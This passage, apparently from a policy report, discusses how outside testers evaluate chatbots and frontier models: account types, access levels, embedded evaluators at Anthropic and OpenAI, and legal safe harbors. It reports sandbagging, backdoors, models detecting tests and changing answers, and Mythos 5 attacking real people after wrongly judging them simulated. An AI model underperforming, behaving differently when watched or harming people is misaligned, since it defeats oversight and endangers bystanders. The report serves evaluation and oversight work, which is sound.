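The device matters mostly for features outside the conversation. A parent's alert can arrive by email, text message or phone notification, and a tester who checks only email may wrongly record that the alert failed. ChatGPT's Quiet Hours, during which a parent can block the app, turned out to depend partly on a setting on the teenager's own device.

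Voice and images can contain warning signs that the words do not. The girl might say "I'm fine" in a flat voice, and a filter that reads only the transcript would miss it. She might upload a photograph of herself and ask what to change. Wang and colleagues at Scale AI note that speech also includes accents, sarcasm and background noise, and warn that tests using computer-generated speech leave much of this out. Common Sense Media did not test voice or image generation.

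Even web search affects test results. Encarnación and colleagues put a set of safety questions to OpenAI's model through the API, and its accuracy fell from 88.5% to 80.6% when they turned search on. The fall was much smaller in the app.

### Matching the access to the claim

Developers sometimes give testers a third kind of access, such as a pre-release version of the product or a special account with extra information. The table compares all three kinds for seven claims a company or critic might make.

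| Claim | Consumer account | API | Access provided by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product refuses a dangerous request | Yes, for that type of account on that date | No; covers the model without the app | Yes, if the version matches the public one |
| The product connects Monday's hint with Thursday's | Yes, with memory on | No, unless testers build a memory themselves | Yes, if the version includes memory |
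| An alert reaches a parent | Yes, with a linked parent account | No | Only if the test version sends real alerts |
| An age estimate catches a child registered as an adult | Partly; a few personas can reveal misses | No | Yes, with error rates for users of known age |
| A banned user stays banned | Partly; testing it costs accounts and may break the terms | No | Yes, with enforcement records |
| The model would refuse even if the filters failed | No | Partly; the API may have its own filters | Yes, with the filters switched off |
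| Few real users meet the harm | No | No | Yes, with data on real use |

The right-hand column has the most "yes" entries, but nearly all of them carry a condition that only the developer can meet. Ahmad and colleagues say that even a pre-release version with all its safeguards in place may lack usage policy enforcement and misuse detection. In their comparison, only the released product fully represents the safeguards that users get, but testers then find failures after the public has encountered them.

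A developer can therefore use early access to find problems while they are easier to fix, but someone should repeat the important tests from an ordinary account after launch. Repeating them also lets outsiders who rely on the developer for access check that the version they received behaves like the one on sale. The claim about the model's own refusals is the exception in the table, because customers never use the model without the rest of the product. Researchers who study such claims need deeper access, which the next section covers.

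### What a thorough test would cost

Suppose a team wants to know how the product's treatment of the girl varies with her account. It picks three ages (13, 15 and 17), two tiers (free and paid), two account histories (new and several weeks old) and two parental control settings (linked and unlinked). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 types of account. If the team writes 50 opening prompts and repeats each five times on every type, it must hold 24 × 50 × 5 = 6,000 conversations. Each of the 12 linked types also needs a parent account, so the team needs at least 36 accounts.

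Testers need to send each prompt more than once because the answers can vary. Encarnación and colleagues sent each of their 401 prompts three times under the same conditions, and in the worst condition about 21% of prompts got inconsistent answers. Only four prompts produced a refusal to answer, and three of those four did so only once in three tries. A team that sent each prompt once could easily have reported a refusal that the next user would not get.

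Usage limits then determine how fast testers can work. Wang, Baumann and colleagues kept to 150 queries every three hours, to respect the companies' limits and reduce the risk of triggering bot detection, and paused for two hours whenever they hit a limit. At that rate, 6,000 single messages would take 120 hours without pauses. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* reports OpenAI's admission that its safeguards become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, so a conversation with the girl needs more than one message. Ten messages per conversation would bring the total to 60,000, which would take 50 days of continuous testing.

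The team could run several accounts at once, or type by hand if the product's terms forbid automation. Common Sense Media's testers sent nearly 400 prompts in a three-hour session. At that speed, typing 60,000 messages would take about 450 hours. If testers reach saturation after 20 hours, as one of Ofcom's interviewees said reviewers often do, the typing would require 23 people, not counting the time needed to judge the replies.

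Account history causes a worse problem. An account is new only until its first conversation, and the plan calls for 250 conversations on each of the 12 types of new account. Starting every conversation on a new account would take 3,000 accounts. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this by using ChatGPT's temporary chats, which kept one conversation from influencing the next, but they could not test what memory does. The older accounts would also become less realistic during testing. By the 250th conversation about food, an account that began as a fairly ordinary teenager's would no longer resemble any real person's.

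This activity also resembles abuse. Wang and colleagues advise companies to ban users who repeatedly seek harmful material and to invest in detecting when one person is behind many accounts. Thirty-six accounts discussing self-harm from the same office would fit both descriptions. Indicator's guide for beginners warns that unannounced testers may be kicked off the service.

A suspension could wipe out weeks of carefully built history. It would also distort the results, because if the product suspends the accounts with the most alarming conversations and the team leaves those accounts out, the report will omit the cases in which enforcement worked. The team should record each suspension as an outcome, with its time and the last few messages before it. A later section covers promises not to suspend testers.

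Few teams could carry out the full plan, so they have to decide what to drop. One option is to start with a basic account and change one feature at a time. That needs only six types of account and 1,500 conversations, but it would miss any safeguard that depends on two features together, such as an alert that requires both a linked parent and a long history.

The choice of test accounts should depend on the claim being tested. A team testing alerts can drop all the unlinked accounts, and one testing the age estimate can concentrate on children registered as adults. Common Sense Media detected no difference in treatment between accounts registered at 13 and at 17. If a small pilot confirmed this for the product being tested, a single teenage age would be enough, which would cut the plan to eight types and 2,000 conversations.

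### What the tester still cannot see

Even with 6,000 well-chosen conversations, the team would have to guess why the product replied as it did. Wang, Baumann and colleagues list nine layers that can affect a reply. They could hold some steady and vary others, but they could not see exactly which model replied or rule out that the company had assigned some accounts to an experiment. Kirgis and colleagues point to one layer that matters a good deal for the girl. OpenAI moves especially sensitive conversations to a different kind of model, which reasons at more length before it replies, and outsiders cannot use a program to test this on a large scale.

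A tester also cannot tell whether the product has changed from one day to the next. Kirgis and colleagues compared results from one GPT-5 API in August and October 2025, when it had the same name both times. In August, harmful behaviours such as reinforcing delusions outweighed helpful ones by roughly ten to one, and by October the ratio had reversed.

It can be even harder to know which version of an app is being tested, because companies release features gradually. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August 2026, but Common Sense Media reports that they launched on 10 September. A team testing in late August would have recorded that no alert appeared, without knowing that the feature had not launched. In another of Common Sense Media's conversations, ChatGPT interrupted a user in crisis to ask which of two replies from "a new version of ChatGPT" was better.

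Testers can watch for changes in the product by sending the same few prompts every day, alongside the main test. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) does something similar with a public website that charts how often AI companies' systems flag the same kinds of Wikipedia page over time. A sudden jump in the results of the daily prompts is a reason not to combine test results from before and after it, though testers can't tell from the jump what the company changed.

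The number of real people who encounter a failure is harder for testers to estimate. Suppose the product fails in 5% of the girl's conversations. If 4,000 teenagers have a conversation like hers each week, 200 of them encounter the failure, and that number rises to 200,000 if 4 million do. A tester can estimate the 5%, but only the company can count the teenagers, and it would have to recognise their hints to do so.

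### Additions that would help

A developer could close all of these gaps without handing over its model. The easiest addition would probably be a version label, a short code that changes whenever the developer alters the model, the hidden instructions, the filters or the settings for a type of account. Testers could then separate results from different versions without learning what any version contains. The label would not make testing less realistic. It would create some security risk, because an attacker could see when a weakness might have been fixed or a new one introduced. The developer could reduce that risk by giving the labels only to testers or by publishing them a few weeks late.

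*AISPA* (2026) makes the more ambitious proposal that independent auditors review a product's hidden instructions in confidence before release. Unlike a version label, this review could reveal an instruction to keep users talking at the expense of their safety. It would also expose commercially sensitive text to more people, and the auditors would still need to test whether the product follows the instructions.

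Enforcement logs would help most with alerts. When no message reaches the girl's mother, a log of the test account could show whether the system missed the hint, detected it but rated it too minor, or sent the alert late. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* reports that alerts in an earlier Common Sense Media test took from 24 to more than 48 hours, when they came at all. These three failures need different fixes. However, an attacker could also use a log to learn which layer to work on. To reduce that risk, the developer could limit the log to the testers' own accounts, leave out the filters' numerical scores, and release it after the test has ended.

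Approved test accounts would solve the suspension problem and could save weeks of preparation if the developer supplied them with realistic histories. However, they reduce realism more than anything else on the list. Testers cannot find out whether bans work by using an account that the company has promised not to ban, and staff who know which accounts belong to testers could treat them better, even without meaning to. To check for special treatment, testers could keep a few ordinary accounts that the company does not know about and compare the results, if the agreement allows it. A stolen test account would also escape the usual monitoring, but expiry dates and spending limits would contain that risk.

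Higher usage limits suit some tests better than others. They would let a team finish repeating its tests before the product changes, but they would also use some extra computing and create more opportunity for misuse. However, no real teenager sends thousands of messages in a day, and a test account that does may set off monitoring that a real teenager's account never would. For most product tests, allowing more accounts, each used at a normal pace, would be more realistic.

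Finally, testers need someone at the company who can answer their questions. Common Sense Media used more than a dozen new accounts to test how quickly an alert would arrive, and received none. OpenAI explained the three-hour wait after linking only when it was sent a draft of the report, and then added the information to its help pages. Some of the accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, so Common Sense Media stood by its interpretation, but knowing about the wait before the test would have removed the doubt.

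Working through a contact person alerts the company that a test is coming, and the company might fix the feature before the test or watch for the testers' accounts. According to *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, Common Sense Media usually asks companies for information before it starts an assessment, and finishes the assessment whether or not they reply. A team can ask how long an account must be linked, or which countries have a feature, without revealing its prompts, its personas or the week it plans to start.

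## How academic and capability evaluators' access needs differ

Capability evaluators measure the most a model can do, and academic researchers often want to explain its behaviour, so both ask developers for access that customers don't have. A customer account is the right tool for testing how a chatbot treats a fifteen-year-old who hints at skipping meals, but refusals and filters make it hard to find out whether the underlying model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

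OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes red teaming as a way to stress-test safeguards, and treats measuring capability as separate work. To measure capability, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a helpful-only model and asked them to try their own biological scenarios from start to finish. The experts then scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

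### What each question requires

Most academic and capability evaluators request access to find out the limits of what a model can do, why it behaves as it does, or whether other people can reproduce a result.

Refusals make a model's ability hard to measure. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 hard questions about viruses, and it refuses 90 and answers eight of the other ten correctly. It has scored 8% on the whole test and 80% on the questions it attempted, but the evaluator can't tell from either figure how it would have done on the 90 it refused. A helpful-only model attempts all 100. The evaluator also needs the developer to switch off the filters, which might otherwise block some of the answers.

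Even a model that attempts every task may not show all it can do. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, can bring out abilities that prompting misses. It also lets evaluators reproduce what customers could do if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before replying) helps evaluators notice sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test. OpenAI gave several outside organisations direct access to this reasoning when they tested GPT-5.

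Detecting rare behaviour takes many samples. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 replies, an evaluator who collects 100 replies has about a 90% chance of missing it. With 3,000 replies, the chance falls to 5%. An ordinary account is far too slow for collecting 3,000 replies to each of several hundred questions.

Access to output probabilities can reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs. A language model writes by giving every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability and then choosing one. Suppose it gives answer B to a multiple-choice question a probability of 30%. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read that figure from a single attempt, while one who sees only the answers might ask 100 times and still typically be off by four or five percentage points. This is less straightforward for long replies, because a model can express the same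 dangerous advice in many ways.

Explaining a model's behaviour requires access to its internals. When a chatbot plans the girl's week of small meals, it may have failed to detect her hint, or detected it and planned the meals anyway. The reply could be identical in either case. A researcher with access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing her message, could look for a signal associated with eating disorders. Finding the signal would suggest that the model detected the hint. To test whether the signal affects the reply, the researcher would have to strengthen or suppress it and see what changes, which requires permission to alter the model as well as inspect it.

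Documents describing a model's hidden instructions and training data can rule out simpler explanations for its behaviour. If the hidden instructions tell the model to avoid medical topics, its failure to mention the girl's health may have nothing to do with what it recognised. If the developer removed material on viruses from the training data, a low score may reflect a real lack of knowledge.

Other researchers can reproduce a result only if the model stays the same. The GPT-5 API changed its behaviour between August and October 2025 without changing its name, so researchers could not repeat an August experiment after the change. A fixed version also lets outsiders check whether a developer published only its best runs. Evaluators also need time to write tests, fix the ones that don't work and run them again.

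### From a research API to three access levels

Bucknall and Trager (2023) set out many of these needs in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, which later work has built on. They reviewed published AI research and interviewed researchers to find out how much access each kind of project needed. They sorted access into five categories: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and obtaining information about it, such as its training data.

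Researchers said that limited access had led them to drop some projects, including studies of behaviour that only the most capable systems show. A lack of information about how developers had built a model also limited what researchers could conclude from their results. Interpretability research, which studies how a model's internals produce its behaviour, needed the deepest access. Many evaluations of capability and safety needed only the ability to sample outputs, preferably after fine-tuning the model, though researchers expected that to change as evaluation moved beyond observing behaviour.

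Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" to give trusted researchers output probabilities, fine-tuning, stable versions, more information about each model, and families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size. This access would be very useful for studying a model but would do little for someone testing the girl's account, because none of the five categories covers age settings, parents' alerts or suspensions.

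The most detailed successor is *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues published in January 2026. It divides access into three parts that affect one another: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. An evaluator with one week can't make much use of 500 pages of documents, while output probabilities can partly make up for a short test because the evaluator needs fewer samples. But even a full description of the training data is unlikely to reveal some flaws that an evaluator could find by looking inside the model.

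Charnock and colleagues combine the three into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs and chain of thought; a helpful-only version; versions from different points in training; filters on or off | Hidden instructions; topics included in or left out of training; safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 working days | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
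| AL2 | Fine-tuning; output probabilities; control over how the model chooses words; the filters' verdicts | Settings for tools and outputs; detailed methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 working days | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Activations and other internals; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; full access to the filters | A detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds | More than 20 working days | A much larger jump, or a release that depends on the results |

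The levels are meant to clarify the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers who sign the Code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define what that includes. It refers to three standards: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. They consider AL1 the minimum for signatories and think developers could already provide AL2. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation, that following best practice may not be enough to comply, and that they knew only what companies had made public about their arrangements.

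Even AL1 provides much more access than some evaluators have received. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, rather than the 20 working days described in the Code as appropriate for most evaluations. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a model with private weights.

AL1 counts as black-box access because the evaluator sees only what the model writes, including its chain of thought. The term "black-box access" can mislead readers who compare reports, because it covers a trust-and-safety team's ordinary account with all the filters running and can also cover a capability evaluator's helpful-only model with the filters switched off.

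### The two groups compared

The table describes typical cases, and there are plenty of exceptions.

| | Trust-and-safety teams | Academic and capability evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | The whole product, as a particular kind of user receives it | Usually the model, sometimes at several points in its training |
| Version wanted | The one the public has today, including recent changes | One that stays fixed and remains available after its successor appears |
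| Safeguards | On, because they are part of what the team is testing | Off to measure ability; on and off to measure what the safeguards add |
| Number of queries | Dozens to thousands, often as long conversations at a human pace | Thousands or more, sent by a program |
| Identity | Hidden from the product, and often from the company, so that testers get ordinary treatment | Known to the developer, which decides whom to trust with deeper access |
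| Secrecy | Personas and prompts stay private until the test ends | Evaluators may have to protect trade secrets and unreleased models for years |
| Publication | Outside teams can usually report what they saw as customers; in-house teams need the company's consent | The developer may review the report, require redactions or, under some contracts, block it |

Access needs conflict most sharply in the rows on identity and safeguards. A special account from the developer, with high limits and no filters, solves most of a capability evaluator's problems but would be nearly useless for testing whether an alert reaches the girl's mother.

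Many evaluators have needs from both groups. Klem and Peters, Kirgis and colleagues, and Encarnación and colleagues each compared apps and APIs in research papers about deployed products, and they needed realistic accounts as much as any trust-and-safety team does. Trust-and-safety teams also benefit from a stable version while they compare a thirteen-year-old's account with a seventeen-year-old's. Some specialists also use deep access to test safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart several versions of their filters and details of how they worked, so that the institutes could find weaknesses more precisely.

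A developer deciding what access to offer should therefore ask what claim the researcher wants to test. A university address doesn't settle the matter.

### When black-box access is enough

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with only black-box access cannot reach high-confidence results. They draw on a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and others; Casper also co-wrote the January paper. No evaluator can try more than a tiny share of the possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on the evaluator's skill at drawing out the behaviour. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger.

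This argument is convincing for claims that a model lacks some behavior or capability. A model with a backdoor could behave perfectly in a million conversations that don't contain the trigger. A developer that says its model cannot give useful help with a weapon is making a claim about every prompt anyone might write, including prompts from people more skilled than its evaluators. Fine-tuning and access to internals give evaluators more ways to disprove such a claim, so a claim that survives these tests deserves more confidence.

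The argument also applies to explaining why a chatbot fails. A thousand transcripts of the girl's conversation might show that the chatbot misses her hint more often when she sounds cheerful, but they would not show what happens inside the model in those cases.

By contrast, the transcript is enough to prove a failure that testers have already observed, without a record of the model's activations. The company may need that record to repair the product, but it already has access to its own model. Testers can also estimate how often the failure occurs for a stated persona and type of account without access to internals, provided they have enough conversations and a fair way of judging them.

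Deeper access can even supply the wrong evidence. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model until it praises a teenager for skipping lunch learns what training can bring out, but not what the released product would tell a teenager. Charnock and colleagues count a released product's safeguards as an obstacle because they can hide the most a model can do. But those safeguards affect what the teenager sees, so testing the model without them would leave out most of what a trust and safety evaluator needs to measure.

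White-box access also has limits. The researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed agreed that mature interpretability methods would be especially valuable for safety evaluations, but disagreed about how attainable they were. Three years later, the methods have improved, but an evaluator who searches a model's internals for deception and finds none may still have looked for the wrong signal. Deeper access makes the claim that a model lacks such behavior more credible, but does not prove it.

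For some risks, the timing of access matters as much as its depth. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argues this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside evaluators have often received only a model's final version, shortly before release. But a company's staff may use a model for months before the public does, and a badly behaved one could cause harm in that time. Apollo's example is a 2026 attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing a final version could not have caught it. The risk also depends on whether the company monitors its models properly and how it responds when something goes wrong, which an evaluator cannot learn from any version of the model.

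### The objections to deeper access

Companies have good reasons to hesitate before granting access. Researchers have used output probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and a careless one could leak a list of weaknesses in the filters. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

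Attackers have targeted evaluators. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had two notable security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole an API key that gave access only to public models. In the other, they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information. The stolen key's limited access illustrates one proposed remedy, which is to give evaluators no more access than the current test requires.

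Charnock and colleagues list other remedies. Evaluators can study a model's internals through a special API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work at the developer's offices. Developers can issue accounts that expire, log who opens which files, screen staff and require confidentiality agreements. Some technical tools are intended to let outsiders test a model without seeing its secrets, but they need to become more efficient and less cumbersome before anyone relies on them at scale.

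Another objection is that outside evaluations take staff time. Somebody at the company has to set up the access, answer questions and supervise, often during the busiest weeks before a launch. A 20-day test may delay the launch, or the developer may change the model so much during the test that the results no longer describe the released version. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and adopting standard terms, so that companies and evaluators spend less time negotiating.

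Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies can probably manage both problems, mainly because banks, drug makers and other industries already admit inspectors. The comparison is reasonable, but inspectors in those industries usually have legal authority. The researchers also suggest that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks because companies often accept outside assessments voluntarily. That argument is weaker, because agreeing to a shallow, one-week test doesn't show that a company thinks a deep one would be worth the risk.

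Few of these security objections apply to trust-and-safety teams. A test account with a realistic history reveals nothing about a model's weights, and testers can check whether an alert arrives without using a dangerous version of the model. The access they ask for carries some risk of misuse, but far less than access to a helpful-only model does.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting evaluators to their offices. Before that, even well-informed reviewers worked largely from what the company sent them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the materials for one review of Anthropic's assessment of automated research: a version of the report with five passages that the public could not read, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

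Anthropic announced the change on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. It said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help criminals or competitors. Instead, evaluators would see the material and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

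METR's publication terms are fairly strong. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing what was removed.

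The terms of an earlier METR review show how much this changed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out five days after the announcement, but METR had agreed to do the work beforehand. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block or redact their review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Readers could know this only because the reviewers disclosed the terms.

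Money could also influence evaluators. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. Critics still see a possible conflict of interest, cite problems in the auditing industry and want stronger government regulation. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, adds in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

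OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms vary, and all are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes in unusual detail the terms of access for Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. Its staff have six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, read the raw chain of thought and review transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can ask for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information from the published report. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish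 results about such models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team is investigating whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether models do so in tests or internal use, and whether anyone would notice. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the project's publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

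METR is examining bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is analysing the internals of OpenAI's models. This appears to be the kind of white-box work Charnock and colleagues could not find in January. But the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

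In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

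The criticism of the access is fair, but the new terms improve on OpenAI's older ones. In 2025, OpenAI reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications before release, and its sample contract treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Under the new terms, assessors can explain publicly what the company withheld, which helps readers judge the findings they do publish. OpenAI still has some control over timing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication.

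OpenAI's initial assessments cover models during training and internal use, so an evaluator could work in the company's offices for months without learning how its chatbot treats a teenage girl. The publication terms would still be useful to trust-and-safety teams, especially the right to report a refusal of access.

### When the model suspects a test

Models often recognise that someone is testing them, a problem that has grown quickly and that deeper access does not solve. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model that notices a test might behave better than it would with a real user, in which case a clean result would be too reassuring.

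OpenAI has reported that its newer models increasingly recognize safety tests and change their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) describes a related loss of oversight that the institute found when testing models before their release. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

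A model can notice that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases where this awareness shaped a substantive choice, and found them in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the forum post that reports these figures, criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The figures therefore measure how often awareness seemed to affect a choice, but not whether it made the choice better or worse.

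Ordinary accounts remove some obvious clues that a test is taking place, but they don't necessarily give better evidence. A tester who uses the girl's app gets the same hidden instructions, memory and tools as a real teenager, while an artificial test has to imitate them. AIAIAI.FYI advises people who build tests to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can give the test away.

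A test conversation can seem artificial even on an authentic account. A girl who introduces herself with her age, her diagnosis and a perfectly punctuated question sounds like a test case, and so does one who raises a different emergency every ten minutes. Anthropic's figure also comes from an automated audit, and Taylor and colleagues focus mainly on agents that carry out long tasks. Neither source shows how often a consumer chatbot detects signs that a distressed teenager is really an adult tester.

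If the chatbot does suspect a test, it might take more care with the girl than it would with a real child, or it might decide that nobody is at risk and help with a request it would otherwise refuse. The second possibility has a serious precedent. During a cybersecurity test by UK AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

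Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The same approach makes sense for the girl's conversation. A company could not dismiss a harmful reply by saying that its chatbot had spotted the tester, because the chatbot might also mistake a real teenager for a tester. A good reply is harder to interpret, because the chatbot might give it only to users it takes for testers.

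Testers can investigate this by sending the same request from otherwise identical accounts in several styles, from a neat paragraph to the short, misspelled messages a teenager might type. If the responses differ, suspicion may not be the cause, because the hint may be harder to recognise in some styles than in others. The developer could also apply Anthropic's kind of internal scoring to the testers' conversations and, with suitable privacy protections, to similar ones with real teenagers. The testers' results would be much easier to trust if their conversations scored no higher for suspicion than the teenagers' did.

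## Getting permission to test and reporting failures

To find out whether a chatbot will help a fifteen-year-old hide that she is skipping meals, a tester has to ask it for that help. Developers' usage policies generally forbid such requests, whoever makes them. Because the test closely resembles abuse, the company may be right to close the tester's account.

Breaking the usage policy usually also breaks the terms of service, the contract a customer accepts when opening an account. The company can then close the account and, in principle, sue. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed weaknesses in their models. Enforcement varied and was often lax at OpenAI, so researchers had trouble predicting what would get them banned.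 The assessors now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI have negotiated their own terms, but a charity or newspaper with a few ordinary accounts usually hasn't.

### Announced, covert and invited tests

A team can tell the company that a test is coming, keep quiet until it has results, or join a programme the company runs.

| Approach | Realism | Independence | Risk to the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | High if the company cannot identify the accounts; lower if it can, or if it fixes the feature first | Fairly high, though the company may press for changes to the plan | Moderate: a contact can help reverse a suspension, but giving notice is not the same as getting permission |
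| Covert | Highest, because the company treats the tester as it would any stranger | Highest until the team needs the company's help to explain a result | Highest: lost accounts, lost work and possibly a legal claim |
| Invited | Varies; special accounts and model versions may differ from the public's | Lowest: the company chooses the testers and the subject, and often controls publication | Lowest, for those who keep to the rules |

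Covert testing is suited to checking claims about enforcement, but it is also the kind most easily cut short partway through. A covert test by the US government, described in a later section, ran into a suspension.

A team can disclose a covert test once it has the results, though Meta's tests of its rivals stayed secret. Common Sense Media tests products through its own accounts and then shows the company a draft, which gives it some of the advantages of both covert and open testing.

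Invited programmes vary in how much they require of participants. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays outsiders for the flaws they report, with up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. Accepted applicants get free access to a version with the same model and filters as Anthropic's most advanced public one, and a set of harmful biological questions that the model should not answer. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement and cannot publish any jailbreak they find without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. A forum post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, notes that OpenAI's bounty for biological risks also requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement.

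Those conditions are reasonable for a technique that might help someone make a weapon. They would work poorly in the girl's case, because parents and schools can use the findings right away.

Researcher access programmes give selected outsiders free or deeper use of a model. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped them get in, and say that unsuccessful applicants to such programmes sometimes heard nothing. Anthropic says it gives free credits to people doing AI research. Credits make testing cheaper, but they don't protect testers from losing their accounts.

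### The 2024 proposal

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers make two voluntary commitments, which they called a legal and a technical safe harbor.

Under the proposed legal protection, a company would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its published rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law that allows lawsuits over access to a computer without permission. It would also make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking the technical locks on copyrighted work, and would waive any of its terms prohibiting the research. If someone else sued the tester, the company would make it known that the tester had acted in good faith.

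Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts for good-faith research, and would not restrict research to avoid findings that might hurt its interests. It would run an access programme with independent review of applications, hear appeals against suspensions, and restore any account it had wrongly closed.

Testers would also have to stay within the systems the rules cover, avoid disrupting the service or harming its users, and leave other people's data alone. They would have to promptly report what they found and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

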